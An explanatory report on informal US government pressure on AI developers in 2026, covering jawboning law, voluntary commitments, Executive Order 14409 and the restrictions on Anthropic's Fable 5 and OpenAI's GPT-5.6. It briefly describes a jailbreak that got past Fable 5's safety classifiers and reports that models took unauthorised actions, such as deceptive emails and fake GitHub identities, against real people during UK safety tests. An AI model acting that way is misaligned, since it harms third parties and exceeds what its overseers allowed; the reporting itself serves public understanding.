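# Informal Government Pressure on AI Developers and the Legal Limits of Jawboning

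## What jawboning is and how American law approaches it

Jawboning is the use of informal pressure by government officials, rather than a law or a formal order, to get a private party to do something. The pressure may come as a phone call, a letter, a remark at a news conference or a request in a private meeting. American officials have jawboned steelmakers, booksellers, radio stations and social media companies, and now the developers of frontier models, which are AI systems among the most capable of their time.

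On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to only a few customers. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the US government had asked it to begin that way, and the company had told the government which partners would take part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number of companies with access at around 20. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

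No law or agency order required this. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. In July, after word spread that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for full release, a White House official objected that "[n]o such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release are up to the company (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

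A security firm that wanted GPT-5.6 for its work that June but was not on the list would have had no refusal letter from any agency. The White House said the choice was OpenAI's, while OpenAI said the limit was the government's idea. The firm would have had no decision to appeal, and a court would have had trouble finding anything to review.

### From steel to social media

The legal scholar Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, defines the practice as pressing others, usually companies, into actions that officials "either cannot or do not want to compel". This covers officials who seek something beyond their authority as well as those who could compel but prefer to ask, who may only be saving everyone some trouble. In testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Volokh (2025), a First Amendment scholar at the Hoover Institution, instead distinguished officials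 who persuade by their reasons and credibility from those who coerce by threatening retaliation. He conceded that this distinction blurs in practice, because it can be hard to tell whether a request has an unspoken "or else" behind it.

The word "jawboning" entered American politics with the steel crisis of 1962. US Steel and other leading producers raised their prices by about six dollars a ton, although the Kennedy administration believed it had an agreement with them to hold prices down. At a news conference on 11 April, President Kennedy called the increases a "wholly unjustifiable and irresponsible defiance of the public interest", according to the JFK Library's transcript, *News Conference 30, April 11, 1962* (1962). He had no power to set the price of steel, but within days his administration turned to its other powers. The attorney general, Robert Kennedy, ordered a grand jury to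 investigate whether the increases broke criminal antitrust law, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Steel Price Rises*, a dispatch from that week. The Defense Department announced that it would review its steel contracts and switch to cheaper suppliers, according to the Mary Ferrell Foundation's *JFK and Steel Bush and Oil*. Time reported that Inland Steel broke ranks with the other producers and Bethlehem Steel retreated. US Steel withdrew its increase on 13 April, according to the blog post *My Father Told Me Businessmen Were SOBs* (2015).

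The episode ended two days after the news conference. The administration got the price cuts by using antitrust and procurement powers, which Congress had granted for other purposes. It never ordered a steel company to cut prices, and had no power to do so. Less than a year later, Lakier notes, all the US steel companies raised their prices again and kept them up.

The practice predates the term "jawboning". In the 1950s, during a panic about juvenile crime, American police and prosecutors wanted lurid paperbacks, comics and films out of circulation. Supreme Court rulings had made formal bans hard to obtain, since most of the material fell short of legal obscenity. Louis Roos, a New York police captain, told a House committee in 1952 that he could arrest a bookseller and seize the stock, but the criminal case would drag on for months, which left the question of what to do in the meantime.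 So officers sent booksellers lists of unsuitable titles and previewed films to advise theatre owners what to cut. Retailers almost always complied, and the police rarely expected to prosecute anyone. One of these campaigns led to Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that informal censorship can violate the First Amendment.

In 1971 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio stations, published a notice suggesting that stations that played songs glorifying drugs might not be serving the public interest. A few weeks later its staff circulated a list of 22 songs. Stations across the country dropped them, and some stopped playing everything by certain artists. The Biden administration had less consistent success when it pressed social media companies over pandemic misinformation. The platforms turned down many of its requests, and Lakier suggests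 that their size and power may be the reason.

### Why officials press intermediaries

Most of these targets were intermediaries, companies that distribute other people's books, songs or posts to the public. They make attractive targets because resisting is rarely in their interest. A radio station that drops 22 songs loses almost nothing, since it can play others, but losing its licence would ruin it. Steel companies had one main product and wanted to protect its price, which Lakier thinks is why they eventually defied Kennedy.

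An AI developer fits neither description well. Its flagship model is closer to steel than to one song among thousands, and OpenAI complained openly that the access process "keeps the best tools from users". But OpenAI gave up a few weeks of broad sales, and much of the burden fell on customers who had to wait. Officials can expect less resistance than the stakes would suggest when the party deciding whether to resist does not bear the full burden of giving in.

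Informal requests are also faster than legislation or regulation. A statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress, and a regulation normally needs a published draft and a public comment period, but an official can make a request by phone. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, says voluntary rules are similarly fast, but warns that they may offer little transparency about how they are made or followed.

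A compulsory permit system for AI models would need statutory authority, and courts would quickly block one that lacked it, according to Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*. The government needs no such authority to make a request of developers, at least as long as compliance remains voluntary.

Informal pressure is also hard for outsiders to see. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in May, in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, that without a settled procedure the government would get access to new models through back channels, on terms that change from case to case. The June order was supposed to supply that procedure through a voluntary framework for early government access. The White House finalised the framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October,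 when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*.

Not every official request is improper. Officials often know things that companies do not. Volokh gives the example of a security official who tells a newspaper that a story will get intelligence sources killed and asks it to blur some details. The editors can still refuse, and they may well be glad of the warning. Lakier adds that public criticism by elected officials can be voters' only check on very large private companies. A rule against all informal pressure would lose these benefits, and the courts have never adopted one.

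### The government bodies involved

Four parts of the US government account for most of the pressure on AI developers.

- The White House sets the policy and sometimes makes the call itself: its Office of the National Cyber Director and its Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).
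- The Commerce Department has two offices that matter here. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with developers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls.
- The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, runs the classified side of the June order. Its director decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models".
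- The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, contains the National Security Agency and is also a large customer. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, argue for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that its actions against the developer Anthropic were unconstitutional.

### The legal ideas

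The First Amendment forbids federal, state and local officials to abridge the freedom of speech, but it does not bind companies. A newspaper does not violate the Constitution by rejecting an article, nor does a developer by closing a customer's account.

The Constitution's limits apply only to state action, meaning conduct that courts attribute to the government. Officials usually carry out this conduct themselves, but a private company's act can also count, for instance when officials forced the company to do it. A plaintiff can also sue the officials over the pressure itself, without suing the company, as the National Rifle Association did in NRA v. Vullo (2024) after a New York regulator allegedly pressured insurers and banks to stop doing business with the group.

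Judicial review is a court's power to examine a government act and set it aside, so there must be an act to examine. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, normally limits review to final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. The June executive order also contains a common disclaimer that the order itself gives nobody a right to enforce against the government. The disclaimer does not remove rights that come from the Constitution or a statute.

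A plaintiff has standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, only if it has suffered an injury, the injury came from the defendant's conduct and not from a third party's free choice (traceability), and a court order would likely remedy it (redressability). The security firm from June 2026 would have trouble showing the last two. OpenAI may have started with a small group for its own reasons, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that it opened the model to everyone on 9 July, which left no exclusion for a judge to lift. The Supreme Court decided the biggest social media jawboning case, Murthy v. Missouri (2024), on standing, without ruling on whether officials had violated the Constitution.

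Government instructions also differ in their legal basis. A statute passed by Congress binds everyone it covers, as does a regulation that an agency writes under powers granted by statute. Orders apply to particular parties. An agency order can bind one company under threat of penalties, while an executive order instructs the president's officials and binds private companies only where a law gives the president that power. A request is not legally binding, and refusing one is not an offence.

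### Order, backed request, opinion

The useful distinction in jawboning law is among a formal order, a request backed by a possible sanction, and a mere opinion.

Two weeks before the GPT-5.6 release, the Commerce Department issued a formal order that put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic then disabled both for all its customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). Orders can also be issued informally, as with the "is informed" letters that BIS often uses to impose a licence requirement on one exporter for particular products. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes these letters as an informal tool, but they count as orders here because the recipient has to obey them.

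A request backed by a threat can look almost the same on paper as an opinion, as two letters from New York officials, both among Volokh's examples, show. In 1980 a city official urged department stores not to stock a board game that mocked people on welfare, and wrote that their cooperation "would be a genuine public service". A federal appeals court found that the letter was a sincere appeal in support of his own political views and contained no threat. Some two decades later the borough president of Staten Island wrote to a billboard company about an anti-gay billboard. He observed that the company drew "substantial economic benefits" from its billboards in the borough, and asked it to contact his legal counsel. The same appeals court held in 2003 that a jury could find an implicit threat in his letter.

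Neither man had direct regulatory power over the business he wrote to. The cases differed in what a sensible recipient could infer from each letter, which a court has to judge from the letter's tone and context and whatever power the official might plausibly use. Volokh wonders how the board game case would have looked if a sheriff had written the letter.

The White House would put the GPT-5.6 request at the harmless end, as a voluntary exchange that left every decision with the company. OpenAI's account mentioned no threat and described the limited release as a short-term step towards broader availability. But the request came about two weeks after the order against OpenAI's chief rival. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) argues that AI companies need to keep the government happy after that order, and HSF Kramer asked how voluntary the review of new models could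 now be. Much therefore depends on whether a sanction against one company can turn a polite request to its competitor into a threat.

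## What developers have agreed to with governments

By the time officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the leading developers had been making promises to the US government for three years. Breaking these promises has rarely carried a legal penalty. The arrangements differ more in how much of them the public can read, which affects whether anyone outside the company and the government would notice a breach.

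### The 2023 commitments

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed that September. Apple signed in July 2024, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation".

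The companies promised to have testers attack their models before release and to share what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They also promised to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported security flaws. They agreed to work on ways to label AI-generated content, report publicly on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and support work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

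The July text covered only models more powerful overall than those then on the market, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it did not apply to a company that stayed just behind its best competitor. In September the White House made the signing company's own best model the point of comparison. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments.

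Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to measure how well the companies had kept their commitments. The commitments included no criteria for judging this, so the researchers divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt. For example, they divided the commitment on risks to society into four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. They then searched the companies' own policies, technical reports and blog posts up to the end of 2024, and used an AI search engine to find documents they had missed. A company received a point for each indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks and press reports did not count.

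The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The average score for the security of model weights was 17%, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI scored above zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company that protects its weights well has some reason not to describe how. Some signers do little model development, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The 17% is therefore better evidence that outsiders could not tell how well the weights were protected than that the weights were easy to steal, for which it is poor evidence. The White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments and no penalty for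 ignoring them. Wang and colleagues suggested that companies making future pledges publish a report six months later, showing in particular what they had changed because of the pledge.

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, then a new office inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements gave NIST access to test each company's major new models before and after public release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they did not provide for telling the public about the testing and did not include all frontier developers.

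The Trump administration restructured the institute into CAISI. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed their own agreements. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* attributes these agreements to national security. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 deals to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, according to Whatschat's *Major AI Firms Commit to US Government Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026). Reports of the agreements mention no penalty for a developer that stops sharing its models.

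The White House was then considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models. Its officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans the week before, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, which is roughly what Trump signed a month later.

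### Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May at an Oval Office ceremony, to which the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein recount that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI and crypto czar, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him that the industry was worried voluntary review could become licensing in practice.

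The leaked draft already had a clause against that, in the same words that Trump signed on 2 June. The review period, however, fell from 90 days to 30, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's client alert. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that developers released six models in one recent three-month span, and Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted whether CAISI had the staff and money to review that many models. A long window would also have penalised developers that took part, because they would have launched later than those that stayed out.

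The main provisions for developers are in section 3 of the order the White House published. In it, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities and setting the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA before designating a model as covered. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn how its model was assessed, but its customers cannot look up the threshold or check whether the model they use is above it. Because only cyber capabilities count, the definition would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen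 but was poor at hacking.

Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get the model early.

Under the order, the government gets up to 30 days of access before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", as the lobbying firm BGR correctly states in its summary, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Press reports often misdescribe this period as the 30 days before public release. The partners get early access after the government does, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners' period can last. For GPT-5.6, the limited release lasted 13 days.

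Section 3(c) of the order, the clause on licensing, only rules out section 3 as a source of authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. That is narrower than the explicit prohibition Cooper and colleagues describe. Agencies keep the powers Congress has given them elsewhere, which section 5(a) expressly preserves. The Commerce Department's export controls on two Anthropic models later that June therefore did not contradict the order.

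Under Section 5(c), the order creates no enforceable rights for developers or users. Section 3(b) makes the government's access subject to confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property protections, but a developer whose model leaked from an NSA computer could not sue for breach of the order. It would need a signed agreement or some other law, and Cooper and colleagues advise developers to insist on such assurances before handing anything over. A hospital left off the list of trusted partners could not rely on the order either.

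A developer that ignores the order altogether breaks no law. According to Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, the only official incentives to take part are reputation and public scrutiny. Cooper and colleagues say, for example, that a developer that skipped the testing would face criticism if its model later turned out to harm national security.

### The unpublished framework

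The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework had been complete by the deadline, but the White House would not reveal what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went over the text with a larger group, which included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini was not sure whether the text was final.

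The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people briefed on those meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered frontier model is a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks, and it excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30 days, the submitted model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limited employee access.

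Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company that submitted its newest model would largely have to stop using it internally while officials examined it. Because developers rely so much on their own models, this would be a far heavier burden than a delayed launch. Nolan also reports that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible and that people from several agencies will share the review.

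If these accounts are right, the framework does not match the order it was meant to carry out. Under the order, coverage depends on cyber capabilities, and open models are not exempt. The reported definition covers any national security risk but excludes all open models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials. Outsiders know about the difference only because someone at the meetings talked to reporters.

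The government has never really explained why it is keeping the framework secret. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and it does not require publication. The White House official told Axios that the lack of classification "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A day later, after the industry meetings, the White House declined to comment, and three people familiar with the discussions said only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside input or something else.

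There are legitimate reasons to keep parts of such a document private. A list of the security measures around an unreleased model, for example, would help anyone planning to steal it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts this. The letter went to Trump on 9 September from 28 organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. It asks for the standards, structure and operational details, and argues that letting officials see new models first also gives them "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public".

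They also raised a competition problem. Large developers have read the rules and helped to shape them, while smaller companies and open-source developers mostly have not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026) makes this its main objection. Open-source developers escape the review, which may help them catch up, but Nolan found some who feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. Some did not know whether they could submit a model at all.

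A developer can decline to submit a model, or presumably withdraw one, without breaking any publicly known rule. One person familiar with the talks said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). As of early December, the full text does not appear to have been published or leaked.

### The September accord and its deadlines

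On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, were not among them. Trump posted the two-page text on his social media site with the signatures attached, so anyone can read the accord, unlike the framework.

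The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models. The developer monitors what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both during training and after release, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord also has a line about models that hack into systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently had to report that their own models did this during testing.

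These promises are more concrete than those of 2023, particularly the outside audit. But the auditors report to the company's board, and Mascellino's account mentions no duty to publish their findings. The weakness that Wang and colleagues found in the earlier commitments therefore remains, and a company's public documents might not show how fully it has honoured the accord.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord's text says it may one day make sense to turn the steps into law, but it creates no regulatory requirement now. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei, who had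 just signed, told reporters that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

Oversight went to a task force that the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "[a] failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord has no legal force, though, and it is hard to say how the task force would respond to such a failure. Its members hold other government posts, and any sanction would presumably have to come from powers unrelated to the accord.

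On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the first deadlines, according to a White House statement on X reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

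The deadlines make some breaches visible for the first time. If a company has no auditor on 1 January, journalists can ask why, but they cannot call an audit late, because no deadline covers when the auditors have to finish. The accord also remains "nonbinding", according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a date faces bad publicity and an annoyed administration.

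### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute also relies on developers' consent for access to their models, since it has no statutory power to demand it. The British government has published legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute makes some of its findings public. In August 2026 it disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5, as Nolan noted. The actions included deceptive emails and fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards for the tests.

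In the European Union, a developer's signature has a legal effect defined by statute. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models there, and for the most capable models these include assessing and reducing serious risks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes ways to meet those duties. A developer that signs and follows the Code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has the same duties but must show by other means that it meets them.

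Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A signatory that abandons the Code loses its simplest proof of compliance, but the Commission can fine it only if it has broken the Act.

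## How access to new models was restricted in 2026

None of the American arrangements gave officials legal power to stop a release. But in the spring and summer of 2026, officials narrowed or delayed access to two developers' strongest models, mostly by asking and once by issuing an order after a request was refused.

### The April objection to Mythos

Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model in early April. Mythos could find unknown security flaws in widely used software and combine them into working attacks, so Anthropic kept it from the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it let a small group of companies use the model to find and patch flaws in their own systems before attackers found them. The project began with 12 American technology and financial firms. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added about 40 US software companies in consultation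 with security agencies.

By late April Anthropic wanted to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos, for a total of about 120. The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April that the White House opposed the plan, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). An unnamed official confirmed the objection to Lowenkron and Anderson that night (*Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). Officials were worried about security, but they also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers without slowing down the government's own use of Mythos, which is more a customer's complaint than a safety argument. The report mentions no threat against Anthropic.

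The objection did not last long. Herrera and Nolan write that some weeks later Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. So officials were probably already approving lists of users before Trump signed the June order. Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post reported that one was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. Other press accounts named SK Telecom, which said the suspicion was baseless. Officials asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company, and a source close to Anthropic said it did so quickly.

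The longer list damaged the security agencies' trust in Anthropic. According to the same Post report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release, so the events of June look less sudden than they did at the time.

### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the Fable launch several times and heard no objection. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn, cites a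 person close to the company who said the government had approved the deployment.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, set off the crisis two days later. Its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it on a call about something else to White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reported.

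Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and no details about the threat. According to Digital Today, Politico reported a gentler request, that Anthropic withdraw the models itself within 24 hours. David Sacks wrote on X that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

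These accounts disagree about the deadline and about how much Anthropic knew, but in all of them an informal request came first and Anthropic did not comply. For the law of jawboning, that sequence matters more than the time of the call. Anthropic's public statement that evening did not mention the request.

The formal letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries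 of concern would use the models, but the requirement also covered Canadians and Germans. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Lawyers dispute whether export law allowed these restrictions.

The letter did not forbid American citizens to use Fable 5. They lost access because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone. This complicates any lawsuit by an American customer, because the loss came from how Anthropic complied with an order about other people.

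Some customers had to consider export controls for the first time. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to search their sales platforms and coding tools for automatic calls to the two models, and to check whether foreign staff or contractors could reach them indirectly. Older Anthropic models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

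### What the two sides said about the flaw

Sacks said the jailbreak gave access to a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put continued sales of its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow trick that turned up a few minor, already known flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both accounts.

On 12 June Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. On 30 June it reported that in its own tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities. It said that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and that every model it tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

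Anthropic screens requests to Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous cybersecurity work. It had deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so Fable 5 blocked some requests that weaker models fulfill. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifiers and still reach only harmless material. Anthropic put Amazon's finding in that category.

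Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with the report's contents, since the researchers had asked what any defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

The government's case is harder to assess because officials disclosed little of it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing office. He also confirmed that the letter had not gone through the review by other departments that licence applications get. Anthropic, by contrast, named models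 that anyone can test, but its claims do not quite settle the matter. Officials may have worried less about what this jailbreak produced than about what the next one might extract from the underlying model, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release without safeguards.

Others suspected that the administration was retaliating. Anthropic had refused earlier in the year to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had labelled it a "supply chain risk", a designation that federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked. Brown wrote in *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* that the June order looked like payback, and asked why a tool too dangerous for every foreigner, including allies, was safe in American hands. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did little to discourage the suspicion when he celebrated on X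 that the Pentagon had already thrown Anthropic out. But two weeks later the administration also held back an OpenAI model, although it had no similar feud with that company. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI agreed to a request, whereas Anthropic received an order after turning one down.

### How the order ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, and the press reported that officials were insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts consider such safeguards impossible for any current model. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later replaced Amodei in the meetings.

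Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he wrote to Brown that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations named in an annex, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he announced that the controls in the 12 June letter "are withdrawn", in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 18 days of controls and 19 days without public access.

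Officials got a new classifier, though not unbreakable safeguards. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought well of the protections in place when Lutnick sent the order.

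The government's lasting gain was the terms Anthropic accepted. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Anthropic said it had committed to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work beside government testers, and set aside computing power for them. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments", according to the law firm Spencer Fane, which called the result a conditional reprieve. Anthropic's pre-release testing had until then been voluntary, with no known penalty, but was now backed by the threat of an export control.

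### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had shown officials its plans for GPT-5.6 and the model's capabilities before they asked for the limited release. Sam Altman told staff about the customer-by-customer approvals on Wednesday 24 June, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026), or on Thursday, according to The Information. The preview opened that Friday, the same day Lutnick restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5.

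Stan called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch before it happened. That is right if the April objection does not count because it concerned who could join an existing programme.

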